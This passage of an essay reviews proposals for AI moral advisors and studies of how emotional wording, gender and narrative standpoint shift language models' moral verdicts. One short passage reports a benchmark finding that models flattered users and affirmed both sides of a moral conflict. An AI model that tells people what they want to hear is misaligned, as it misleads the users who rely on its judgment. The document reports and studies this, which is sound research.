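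The match is closest on consistency. Given the same criteria, facts and request, the software would always return the same answer. A program that follows explicit rules can easily guarantee this, but a language model may be consistent in the wrong way. In the Ash Center's *Crocodile Tears*, a researcher describes giving AI models dilemmas between two important values. The models called the choices difficult, yet in 87% of the dilemmas they almost always picked the same option, which suggests a hidden ranking of values. The advisor Giubilini and Savulescu want would have to apply the user's ranking instead.

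The last trait of Firth's ideal observer is that it is otherwise normal. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the advisor isn't a person and so can't be a normal one. They say that the user and the software together are normal in every respect that the user hasn't delegated. This change matters because only normality kept Firth's observer from enjoying everyone's suffering equally, and in the advisor's case that safeguard depends on who is using it.

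### Disgust and the work it does

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that emotions matter for the function they perform, and that software can perform the same function better. This is their answer to the many philosophers and psychologists who think that emotion is essential to morality, a view that seems to count against an advisor without emotions.

Their main example is disgust, which began as a defence against poisons and parasites. People now also feel it at conduct they consider impure or unfair. It alerts us to a possible problem before we have thought about it and saves us a long calculation. But it is unreliable, because it need not track anything morally relevant. Some people feel disgusted by gay sex, for example, and people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality. The advisor would do the calculation we skip when we rely on such reactions, and would point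 out which features of a situation matter by the user's standards.

This argument is persuasive for some emotions. Fear makes people overestimate the chance of a bad outcome, so a table of figures is a better guide to the odds. Disgust supports the argument less well. Some people, including the American bioethicist Leon Kass, think that repugnance can itself be a reason to consider something wrong. If they told the advisor so, it would flag whatever disgusted them, more thoroughly than they could. To call this a bias, we need a standard that neither the feeling nor the software provides.

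### Is caring a function too?

Caring about someone certainly serves some of the same functions as disgust. A trustee who cares about the pensioners reads all their letters and notices who has been going without heating. Software could search the letters faster and miss less.

But caring also makes the contents of the letters matter. A smoke detector is better than a nose at finding a fire, and it is useful because people don't want their houses to burn down. The advisor can report that 300 people will each lose £40, but this counts against the theft only if the user's principles treat such losses as a reason against it. We can judge which method of drawing attention is better once we know what deserves attention, and caring is a large part of how people decide that.

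A defender of the argument could reply that caring is just a more complicated function. On this view, to care about people is to have a lasting preference for their doing well, which shapes what one notices and chooses. Coons's civil servant, who promotes welfare from a spreadsheet and loves nobody, would then care in every way that affects decisions, and so could a program. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes for the sake of argument that a machine without consciousness, which would have at most functional equivalents of emotions, could be a competent moral agent that responds to moral reasons. Semler argues that we should still sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker, in cases that involve relationships or certain kinds of responsibility.

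This division seems sensible. A pensioner who wants the money back may not mind whether the official who returns it feels anything, but one who wants an apology probably will. Even if functional caring is enough for good advice, Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor doesn't have it. The civil servant has a settled preference for welfare, while the advisor would promote welfare for one user and obedience to scripture for the next.

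Giubilini and Savulescu admit that users must still endorse their software's advice and act on it themselves. On a view like Hume's, to judge an act right is to feel approval of it, so users would need feelings to endorse the advice. They also need feelings to act on it. Some people with brain damage that affects sympathy, shame and guilt know how they should behave but don't behave that way. Giubilini and Savulescu's partial remedy is to add sensors that detect unhelpful states in the user. For example, low blood sugar is associated with aggression within couples, so a warning might persuade someone to postpone an argument until they have eaten. This could help people who already want to behave well.

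### When the user's principles are cruel

Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the advisor works equally well for a saint and a psychopath, so they want filters. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, give the example of a user whose principle is to make others suffer as much as possible. Any useful filter would reject that principle. But whoever decides which principles the filter rejects takes a moral position, and the proposal left such positions to users because people disagree about them.

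Giubilini and Savulescu reply that liberal societies already protect life and enforce tolerance without first settling what morality is. That is a good reason to have some filters, but filters modelled on the law would still allow a lot of cruelty. Suppose a landlord may lawfully end any one of ten leases and asks the advisor which tenant would suffer most from losing their home. Because the question involves no killing or stealing, an advisor with filters against only those two things would collect the tenants' ages, illnesses and savings and answer accurately.

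A decent person would refuse to answer because they would care what happened to the tenant. The programmers could add a filter against deliberate cruelty, then another for the next case they hadn't foreseen. Each filter would add to the software a little of the designers' concern, which the user lacked. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that later versions could show users the full consequences of their acts, suggest other values and "perhaps even" persuade them. Such an advisor would need principles that didn't come from the user, and someone would have to choose them.

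### Values that will not keep still

In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), the psychologist Yuxin Liu and three colleagues doubt that the method would work even for users with good principles. They argue that people don't have a stable set of values to enter into a program. What people think is permissible varies with how someone describes the case, for instance whether the harm involves physical contact. A single experience, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change how much racial justice matters to someone. Users are never free of such influences, so there is no point at which they can record their true values.

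A trustee might configure the advisor to give great weight to trust after reading about a pensions scandal, and more weight to saving lives after visiting a children's hospital. Giubilini and Savulescu could say that this is the instability they want to correct. Liu and colleagues answer that some of it is valuable, because people need to respond flexibly to new situations. Both have a point, because the visit may have taught the trustee something about illness or merely led them to favour one child over 300 others. To tell which, we have to ask whether the trustee is now better informed or only more partial, and Firth's traits were meant to answer such questions.

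Filters have a similar problem because most simple rules have exceptions. A rule against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to buy from minority-owned businesses, and a rule against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu think exceptions are rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that values conflict every day.

People would also judge the advice with the same biases it is meant to correct. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgment when it fitted their existing moral and political views. They expect users to accept advice they agree with and reject the rest, reducing the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the software also learned from what users accepted, it would offer more and more of what they liked.

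Language models show a similar pattern. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models tended to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. The clerk and an angry pensioner could consult the same model and both come away reassured. A firm set of principles might at least protect the user from flattery, which favours Giubilini and Savulescu's original design.

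Liu and colleagues see more promise in an advisor for hospital doctors. Medical ethics already has widely shared principles (respecting patients' choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), and hospitals have trained ethicists and plenty of records. But they note that IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had used as a model of software that advises doctors, made some unsafe recommendations about cancer treatment. It also optimized only for the longest disease-free survival, leaving out whatever else mattered to the patient. IBM shelved it in 2020.

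### Being told and being shown

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that even if the software works and users follow its advice, this would not make them better people. They distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If I tell you that it is raining and you take my word for it, your belief depends on my reliability, but if I point at the window and you look, it depends on your own eyesight.

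An *authority machine* gives moral advice for users to accept on trust, while an *inspiration machine* helps them see the reasons for themselves. Landes and colleagues class Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor as an authority machine. Users choose their principles at the start and may then feel that their moral work is done. They needn't understand how a recommendation follows from those principles, so they will be no better at judging the next case without the software. At worst they will lose skills, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation do. Landes and colleagues add that such an advisor helps only people whose values are already right.

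They prefer a "Socratic" advisor, an idea from Lara and Deckers, which asks users for their reasons, points out contradictions and supplies facts. They also recommend iSAGE, a later proposal by Giubilini and others for a language model trained on a person's past views and decisions. It would help users notice how their values have changed, which partly answers Liu and colleagues. An inspiration machine need not be an expert, or even sincere. In one of their examples, a colleague jokes that a biologist has botched her statistics, and the biologist thinks back over her draft and finds that she has.

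The classification is a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, who expect surprising advice to make users think again. A utilitarian whose advisor recommends giving away half their income might decide to give a third instead, or abandon utilitarianism. Landes and colleagues can reply that nothing in the design encourages such rethinking, and that people tend to think their own values superior and are slow to change them.

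Whether the complaint is serious depends on what the advisor is for. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, and by that definition obeying a machine achieves very little. The pensioners, however, would be glad of a clerk who left their money alone merely out of obedience to a phone. We might reasonably want both an authoritative machine for the clerk to obey on Friday afternoon and a Socratic one for the clerk to reason with in the years before.

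A Socratic advisor doesn't avoid the problem of cruel principles either. It can show the landlord that two of his beliefs are inconsistent, but a consistent landlord may still want to evict the most vulnerable tenant. If it also asks him to imagine the tenant's first night without a home, somebody has decided that the question is worth asking. Smith would say that the question can move the landlord only if he is capable of sympathy.

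### A kidney at three in the morning

Another proposal bases its standard on many people's judgments. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which patient will get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon has no time to read the charts and presumably likes some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want software that predicts what the surgeon would decide if properly informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

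Their method has several steps:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the list for clarity, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients in whom these features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. They may also choose to flip a coin.
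4. Use machine learning to find the model that best predicts each person's choices.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. They disagreed about criminal records and dependent children.

The corrections in the last step rely on further experiments. To measure ignorance, the researchers would give people different amounts of information and see how their choices change. To measure confusion, they would vary the number of features shown. Suppose someone gives great weight to a patient's smoking when comparing nine features, but none when comparing three. That weight may come from being overwhelmed, in which case the model can leave it out when predicting the choice. But smoking may really matter more in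 combination with another feature, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg grant that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. To limit bias, the researchers would hide features such as race. They would then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney, since a postcode can reveal race.

The surgeon still makes the decision. If the model's output matches the surgeon's judgment, the surgeon can be more confident. If it doesn't, the surgeon has reason to stop and perhaps call a colleague. The corrected judgments are only evidence of what is right, so the theory doesn't need the model's output to *make* anything right. The model can also predict what people with feelings would choose without having feelings itself.

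Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain who supplies the care better than Giubilini and Savulescu do. It comes from the people who took part, and correction removes only some of its distortions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count intense emotion among these distortions, because anger or fear can fix our attention on a few facts, but they don't try to find out how people would choose if they felt nothing. They require their ideal observer to be informed, rational and impartial, but not dispassionate.

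The method can still go wrong if almost everyone shares the same fault. The researchers treat a feature as a source of bias largely because survey participants say it should not count. In a society of slaveholders, most participants might have said a patient's being a slave should count, and the corrected model would have reflected that view. More information would have changed some of their minds, as it helped change John Newton's, but the experiments can show only the effect of information the researchers think to provide.

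### Testing language models for the job

Galatolo and colleagues examined how well existing language models could act as moral assistants. They wanted to test the reasoning as well as the verdict, because a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. In their framework, the assistant starts from general values such as loyalty, turns each into a precept for the situation, and checks whether the consequences of each possible act satisfy or violate that precept. In one scenario, a doctor called Lucas has a dying patient who wants help to end their life. The value of sanctity becomes the precept that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient to die would violate it.

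The researchers tested 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Half the test asked models to rate pieces of reasoning that people had already rated. In the other half the models wrote their own reasoning, and a smaller model trained on the human ratings marked it. The overall score was

½ × (average F1 when rating) + ½ × (average accuracy when writing) − 10 × (rating error ÷ 1.5),

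where F1 is a measure of accuracy that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, averaged 52.2 for rating and 83.4 for writing. Its rating error of 0.84 cost it 5.6 points, for a total of about 62 out of a possible 100. Larger models generally did better, although in three of the four families the largest did worse than the next largest.

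Models were worse at deriving a precept from a value than at applying one. When they rated reasoning that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the best accuracy was 42% for deriving precepts and 71% for applying them. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first task had five possible answers and the second only two. But 17 of the 18 models also did worse at deriving precepts when they wrote their own reasoning, which was marked pass or fail. Those marks are rough, since the marking model's verdicts matched people's only about three times in four.

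Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models and those trained to reason at length before answering, and by late 2026 much stronger models had replaced the ones they tested. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what a moral assistant could do now. The difference between the two tasks may last longer, because it also affects Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor. Finding restaurants that serve free-range eggs mostly means applying a precept, but much more is needed to work out what loyalty requires of a clerk with a sick child and 300 pensioners. A user who enters "loyalty" as a principle leaves the software to decide what loyalty requires, which is the hardest part.

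The framework also has no step for weighing one precept against another. The assistant would report that loyalty to the pensioners counts against the theft and that care for the daughter counts in its favour. Galatolo and colleagues omit the weighing deliberately, because they want users to decide for themselves. The clerk would understand the problem more clearly but would still have to decide how much each side mattered.

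## Emotional wording and the verdicts of language models

Giubilini and Savulescu expected software to be dispassionate because it has no emotions. GPT-4o seemed to support this when a sympathetic defendant did not affect its decision, but that was one model deciding one case. Researchers have since tested many more models and cases, changing the emotional content of a case while keeping the conduct the same, to see whether the verdict changes.

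### A puppy bought with joy or remorse

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, selected 4,678 situations involving contested norms from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In one, someone buys a pedigree puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a dog from a shelter.

GPT-5.1 then picked one positive and one negative emotion for each situation from a list of twelve. It inserted them using one of four templates: "Feeling joy", "Out of joy", "In my joy", or an adverb such as "proudly". It could not add a reason for the emotion. The puppy buyer's post became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" in the other. Seven models rated all three versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

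| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive | Order reversed, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
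| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Positive emotions raised the average acceptability rating in six models, and negative ones lowered it in five. But remorse usually raised the rating, while relief, pride and joy sometimes lowered it.

The last two columns come from a second dataset, of 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, the narrator claims to be justified in expecting a boyfriend to take them to dinner. Two versions give a good reason (it is their anniversary, or the narrator's birthday) and two give a bad one (his brother has died, or the narrator cheated on him). All four get the same added emotion.

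Saim and Jiang illustrate their measure with a hypothetical model that at first gives the reasonable claims an average of 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, a gap of 2.5 points. With a negative emotion added, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5. The gap is now −0.5, meaning the model rates the unreasonable claims higher, and Saim and Jiang count this as a reversal.

Negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, and positive emotions tended to raise the ratings of unreasonable claims more. The order of the four ratings could reverse only because emotions moved them unequally. The limits of the scale may partly explain the unequal effects, since a claim already rated 2 has little room to fall.

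The highest reversal rate, 20%, came from one small model. It measures changes in the order of claims within a group, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all verdicts changed from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". The measure also counts groups that a model first ordered wrongly and then corrected. Asking the same model the same question twice would probably produce some reversals too.

More capable models' ratings generally shifted less on average. Negative emotions changed Qwen-3-30B's average rating by only 0.15 points, but its individual ratings moved up and down at least as erratically as those of its smaller relative. GPT-5.1's average and individual ratings both changed little.

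The prompt may also have encouraged the effect. It presented all three versions together and included an instruction to consider how much acceptability changes "with emotions added". This could easily imply that acceptability ought to change.

### Are people any steadier?

Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of the situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern common among the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people's ratings do not shift in this systematic way, but four raters are too few to show that.

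A larger survey, Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), found that emotional wording does change people's judgments. It used dilemmas in which someone must break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Sauter and Schirmer made the suffering more vivid, with phrases like "terrified screams", while trying to keep the outcomes the same. Across 20 dilemmas and 132 participants, this made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose breaking the rule. Most of the 22 models also shifted towards breaking it. The study gave each model each version in a separate session, so the model could not compare versions.

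The two experiments differ in whose emotion they add. A narrator's joy at buying a puppy doesn't affect the dog in the shelter, whereas a hostage's terror is part of what the rescuer is trying to end. People may reasonably give the terror more weight, and a vivid description may help them notice it.

Sauter and Schirmer also found that models that followed the rules strictly in the plain versions shifted their verdicts about as much as the others when emotional wording was added. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to this wording than older ones, but newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive, so greater capability doesn't reliably make a model less sensitive.

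### When defendants speak

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* simulates trials in which defendants have about fifteen sentences to persuade the jury. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practising lawyer checked, and created twelve jurors whose political views ranged from very conservative to very liberal. In one case, a woman has stabbed her partner during a fight. In her statement, she describes weeks of threats and her fear for her child, and says she is sorry beyond words.

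Twenty models acted as the jurors and made 432,000 decisions in all, on cases with and without the statements. The study scored the severity of each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime).

Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same after the statement. When verdicts changed, they more often became harsher, and average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models. The statement made 19% of Qwen3's verdicts harsher and 11% more lenient, while for Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 5% and 15%. No model's average severity changed by more than 0.6 points.

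The statements contained excuses, explanations and admissions as well as emotion, so the verdicts don't establish that juries of language models treat defendants more harshly for emotional wording. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without the statement and convicted him with it, citing "his own admission" as well as the financial evidence. The same admission in less emotional wording might have harmed his case as much.

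The lawyer also rated how emotionally powerful and how remorseful each statement was. In a modest majority of the models, more powerful statements went with *lighter* verdicts. Remorse helped with some models and hurt with others, and had no clear effect in about half. Emotional statements could therefore count against a defendant, but the emotion was often not what did the damage. (A political match between juror and defendant mattered more than either.)

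Twelve people without legal training judged 25 of the cases, and the statements affected them in much the same way. They became harsher in 17% of their decisions and more lenient in 13%. Their most common reason for becoming harsher was that they took remorse as a sign of guilt.

### A broken iPad

The facts of a case can change a model's judgment even without emotional language. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a student, Lucia, lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Five models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. The damage is not evidence about Lucia's character, yet all five models rated her higher when she was the victim. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5 for people in an earlier experiment.

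The same models were mostly better than people at ignoring prestige. In one test, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. The university changed the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for people. In another test, four of the five models made a prestigious company pay about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as an ordinary one for the same discrimination. The fifth, like people, made it pay about three times as much.

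These figures are rough, because each is an average of ten answers, and repeated answers about the death sentence could be as far apart as 3 and 9. But they suggest that a model that resists one irrelevant fact may not resist another. A court that tested a model only for deference to famous employers might not notice that it was too generous to victims.

### Evidence, imitation or something like an emotion

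Suppose our clerk writes to the trustees, "With deep remorse, I took £12,000 from the fund." A model judges the theft less severely than it would have without the first three words. Whether the model made a mistake depends on why those words changed its verdict.

The model may be treating the remorse as evidence of the clerk's character, as Hume might. Likewise, the phrase "Out of compassion" in Saim and Jiang's template supplies a motive, which matters to Smith's spectator. Some of the shifts they measured may therefore be ones a good judge would also make.

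This explanation also helps us understand why remorse has opposite effects. The Reddit narrators have already said what they did, so remorse can only affect what we think of it. In a disputed trial, remorse may suggest that the defendant committed the act. But the explanation fails for Lucia, and it doesn't work well for the dinner claims, because the narrator's mood has no obvious bearing on whether a birthday is a better reason than having cheated.

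The model may instead have picked up associations from human writing, as Saim and Jiang suspect. People who write that they acted "out of compassion" are usually defending what they did, and people who mention disgust are usually condemning something. A model could learn to raise or lower its ratings accordingly without working out what the emotion shows in a particular case.

Models can also imitate and exaggerate what people *say* about emotions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told the small model Qwen3-4B to act as though it were afraid and offered it a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. It almost never gambled, however good the odds. Frightened people also avoid risk, but they still consider the size of the prize. The model seems to have applied a rule that frightened people play safe.

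Finally, emotional wording may produce an internal state that affects a model's later behaviour somewhat as an emotion would. Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without mentioning them, by adding a pattern associated with an emotion to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Inducing disgust this way made the model's moral condemnation harsher. This shows that a change inside a model can alter its verdicts, but not that reading an emotional statement causes the same change.

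Berg and Kaiser (2026) provide the most direct evidence that such states can last in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had models describe two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and kept the text fixed. While a model processed the passages about one zone, they added a positive or negative pattern to its activations. They then removed the pattern and asked the model which zone it would rather continue in. In five of seven models, a positive pattern made the model favour that zone and a negative one made it favour the other.

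The state did not seem specific to the model. The effect was about as large when the passages described a visitor called Maya instead. The state also changed the models' predictions about someone called Sam, who had never been to either zone. This looks more like a good or bad opinion of a place than a mood. Berg and Kaiser do not claim that the models experienced anything.

Sauter and Schirmer come closest to connecting such states with emotional wording. They measured how activations in Llama-3.1-8B differed between the plain and vivid versions of their dilemmas. Subtracting this difference cancelled the shift towards breaking the rule, and adding more of it enlarged the shift. Vivid descriptions of suffering evidently influence the model's verdicts through this difference, but it need not be an emotion, since it might only represent how much harm is at stake.

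Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They removed patterns associated with emotions from two small Qwen models, which then became worse at telling positive tweets from negative ones. The loss was one to two percentage points greater than after random changes of similar size. The patterns evidently contribute to this task, but Khan and colleagues do not conclude that the mechanism is specifically emotional, because other parts of the model also carry information about what is good or bad.

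Even a state that did everything an emotion does might not be a feeling. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates what a state causes from what, if anything, it is like to be in it. Zare adds that an emotion normally has coordinated effects on attention, memory and readiness to act, and that experiments have not yet shown such coordination in language models.

### Unfeeling and unswayed

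Whether or not language models feel anything, an unfeeling judge can be swayed by emotional language. The trustees could write a spreadsheet formula that took a month off the clerk's punishment for every "sorry" in the letter. The spreadsheet would feel nothing, but a clerk who apologised six times would get a lighter punishment than one who apologised once. A judge can also have feelings without giving in to them, as the law students in the general's appeal showed.

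A judge without emotions would lack the personal ones that Firth ruled out, but could still favour whoever writes the most moving letter. Firth's definition of impartiality also allows this, because "writes movingly" is a general property.

Firth's observer already knows exactly how sorry the clerk is, so the letter's wording can't mislead it, but a language model may have only the letter. Suppose two clerks commit the same theft and regret it equally, but only one can put that regret into words. A model that treats remorse as evidence will probably judge the fluent clerk more leniently, even if it reasons sensibly from what it has read.

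The trustees could partly guard against this by having someone rewrite both letters in the same plain style and asking the model again. If the verdicts still differed, they would know that eloquence was not the reason. But they should not want a model that never responds to emotional content, because it would judge a theft committed out of spite the same as one committed out of fear for a child. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's ratings moved so little because it is hard to manipulate or because it misses emotional details that matter.

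## Language models proposed as impartial spectators

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their software on Firth's observer and expected it to work without feelings. Other writers have proposed AI as Adam Smith's impartial spectator. That role seems harder for AI to fill, because Smith's spectator approves of people by coming to share their feelings.

### A stranger who knows more

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, discusses three criticisms of Smith's theory: the spectator shares the biases of the society that formed it, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and we can't tell in advance whether its advice is justified. Tomczak thinks AI could help with the first two. People build their spectator from one lifetime's experience, usually in one society, while a model could learn from a far wider range of people and circumstances.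 Anyone can also ask it a question. Tomczak wants people to consult the model as well as their own conscience when they suspect their judgment is biased, and to remain responsible for what they do.

Tomczak also sees problems with the proposal. A model that has learned only from our society will repeat our prejudices and may strengthen them. If it has learned from many societies, it needs a way to choose whose reactions bear on the case, which more knowledge doesn't provide. The third complaint also still applies. If the model's verdict on the theft conflicts with the clerk's conscience, the clerk still can't tell which is better justified, even if the model's explanation is clear.

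Tomczak's view of feeling is less clear. Tomczak says the machine would add a "dispassionate" layer of assessment, but also that a spectator has to understand emotions, "without which there cannot be true sympathy". These claims are compatible if a machine can understand an emotion without having it. But Smith used "sympathy" to mean sharing a feeling, so a machine that only understood the clerk's fear would not have sympathy in his sense. Tomczak concludes that a real artificial spectator would have to be much more than the models of the time, and that for now AI might give us "hints on how our actions are viewed by others".

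### The view from everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (2026), a draft paper by W. Russell Neuman of New York University, suggests that a language model may approach impartiality by learning how people in many positions see things without occupying any of those positions itself. A model has no class, nationality or childhood, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. Rawls sought impartiality in the opposite way, by having people choose principles without knowing who they were. Neuman calls the model's perspective a "view from everywhere", in contrast to Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

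Neuman doesn't claim that models really are impartial, and lists four mechanisms that could make their verdicts look that way:

- The model may reason as Rawls wanted, ignoring identity, protecting basic liberties and looking after the worst off.
- It may average its training text, producing a statistical compromise among the positions it found there.
- It may reproduce the dominant outlook in that text, which comes disproportionately from educated, English-speaking professionals.
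- Its developers may have taught it to sound impartial, by rewarding answers that mention fairness, inclusion and the avoidance of harm.

Averaging people's reactions would not make a model into Smith's spectator. People also start from the reactions of those around them, but they learn to discount judges who are misinformed or have something to gain. An average includes those judges' reactions, so it keeps any bias that most of them share.

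A model might recommend helping the clerk's daughter for any of the four reasons, so Neuman proposes to separate them by changing one thing at a time. A model would decide the same question first with no assigned identity, then as someone rich or poor, an employer or a worker, and finally without being told which position it would occupy. Some tests would replace familiar groups with invented ones, called the Orins, Belans and Taves, that differ only in things like income and health. Others would make a historically dominant group the worst off, to show whether the model recommends helping people who are disadvantaged or people its training text usually describes as disadvantaged. Researchers would also compare base models, trained only to continue text, with fine-tuned models, trained further to give answers that people approve of.

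The abstract refers to data comparing humans, base models and fine-tuned models on classic moral dilemmas. The draft describes the tests but reports no experiment or results, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis.

Neuman has published some results on dilemmas elsewhere, though without base models or human participants. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked eight models about Heinz, a man who steals a drug he can't afford in order to save his wife. When pressed, all eight approved of the theft. Smith's spectator condemns even a poor man who steals from a rich one, but this druggist charges an extortionate price and Heinz has already tried every lawful alternative. Neuman and colleagues point out that the story directs sympathy towards Heinz, and they suggest varying the druggist's motives. The models' agreement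 gives the clerk little support, because the pensioners overcharged nobody.

### Changing who deserves the raise

Other researchers have run simple versions of the test Neuman has in mind, which changes the person's identity but not the circumstances. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) began with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." Half made fair claims and half unfair. Each sentence appeared in 27 versions, in which the subject became "you", "she", "Ethan" or "they", or gained a phrase such as "as a man". Nine models labelled all 14,850 sentences fair or unfair.

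Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine, called claims by non-binary people fair 24 percentage points more often than claims by people described as men or women. It called men's claims fair 20 points less often than those of the other two groups. Claims addressed to "you" did 10 points worse than the rest. All nine models favoured women over men, by 2 to 14 points.

The wording may explain part of this. Someone who says "As a man, I deserve a raise" could be offering their sex as a reason, and a model might rate that reason lower than belonging to a group that often faces discrimination. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the models simply learned an association from texts about non-binary people, which often discuss equality and express empathy. On either explanation, the models were responding to something besides how hard the person worked. Asking several models would not help much, because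 the stronger ones tended to favour the same versions. The rankings of Grok 4 and Gemma 2 27B correlated at 0.94.

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) used longer cases and newer models. They wrote 1,298 confessions of bad behaviour, each with a male and a female version. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Across ten models, the share of replies that put all the blame on the narrator was 23 percentage points higher for men than for women in conflicts between couples, and 6 points higher in public conflicts. For GPT-5.4, the gaps were 22 and 3 points.

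The figure for couples probably overstates the effect of the narrator's gender, because the partner's gender changed too. The man had wronged a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend, so the models may have been reacting partly to the victim's gender. In the public cases, only the narrator's gender changed. The gap was slightly smaller for minor violence (19 points) than for financial control (21 points), which counts against the explanation that the models treated men as more dangerous.

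Si and colleagues also compared a small base model with fine-tuned versions of it, and found that fine-tuning often made the language about men more punitive. This is relevant to Neuman's fourth mechanism, because the training that teaches a model to talk about fairness may also make it less even-handed. However, this comparison used only one small model. Neither study had people judge the same cases, so the models might still be less biased than people are, as Tomczak hoped.

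Frazer (2016) argues in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality* that Smith's impartial spectators are usually real people who have no stake in a dispute and no connection with anyone in it. This natural impartiality is often good enough. But a spectator with no stake can still be partial, because they may take a liking to one side. A language model has no savings in the pension fund, but the experiments suggest that it may still favour some of the people involved. Neuman warns that models may not stay disinterested either, as organisations give them lasting objectives and roles. If the fund employed a model to protect its assets, the model would be judging the clerk on behalf of one of the parties.

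### The same quarrel from both sides

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested what happens when a model takes one party's point of view. They chose 131 Reddit forum quarrels on which human raters had split evenly. Models scored each quarrel from 1 (the narrator was to blame) to 5 (the others were). In an additional test, two models judged the quarrels first as outsiders, then imagining themselves as the narrator, and then as the narrator's opponent.

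| Standpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

When the models judged from either party's standpoint, they shifted blame towards the other party. The average score moved by about 1.5 points on a scale spanning 4 points.

This doesn't disqualify the models, because Smith's spectator also imagines being each of the people involved and would presumably notice how different the quarrel looks to each. The spectator must then judge from a position that belongs to neither, so the outsider's score matters most. Llama's was not very stable, rising from 2.71 to 3.05 when the researchers reversed the order of the two possible answers, while GPT-4o's fell from 2.72 to 2.59. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model can use what it learns from imagining both sides to reach a fairer verdict. A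 trustee who only asked a model to imagine being the clerk would probably get a defence of the clerk.

A model's verdict can depend on the point of view from which a conflict is told, even if nobody asks the model to take a side. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), one model retold 2,939 posts from the same forum in neutral language, in either the first or the third person, without changing the conflict. Four other models changed their verdicts in 24% of cases. After trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, they changed their verdicts in 7.5% of cases, about as often as when they judged the same post twice.

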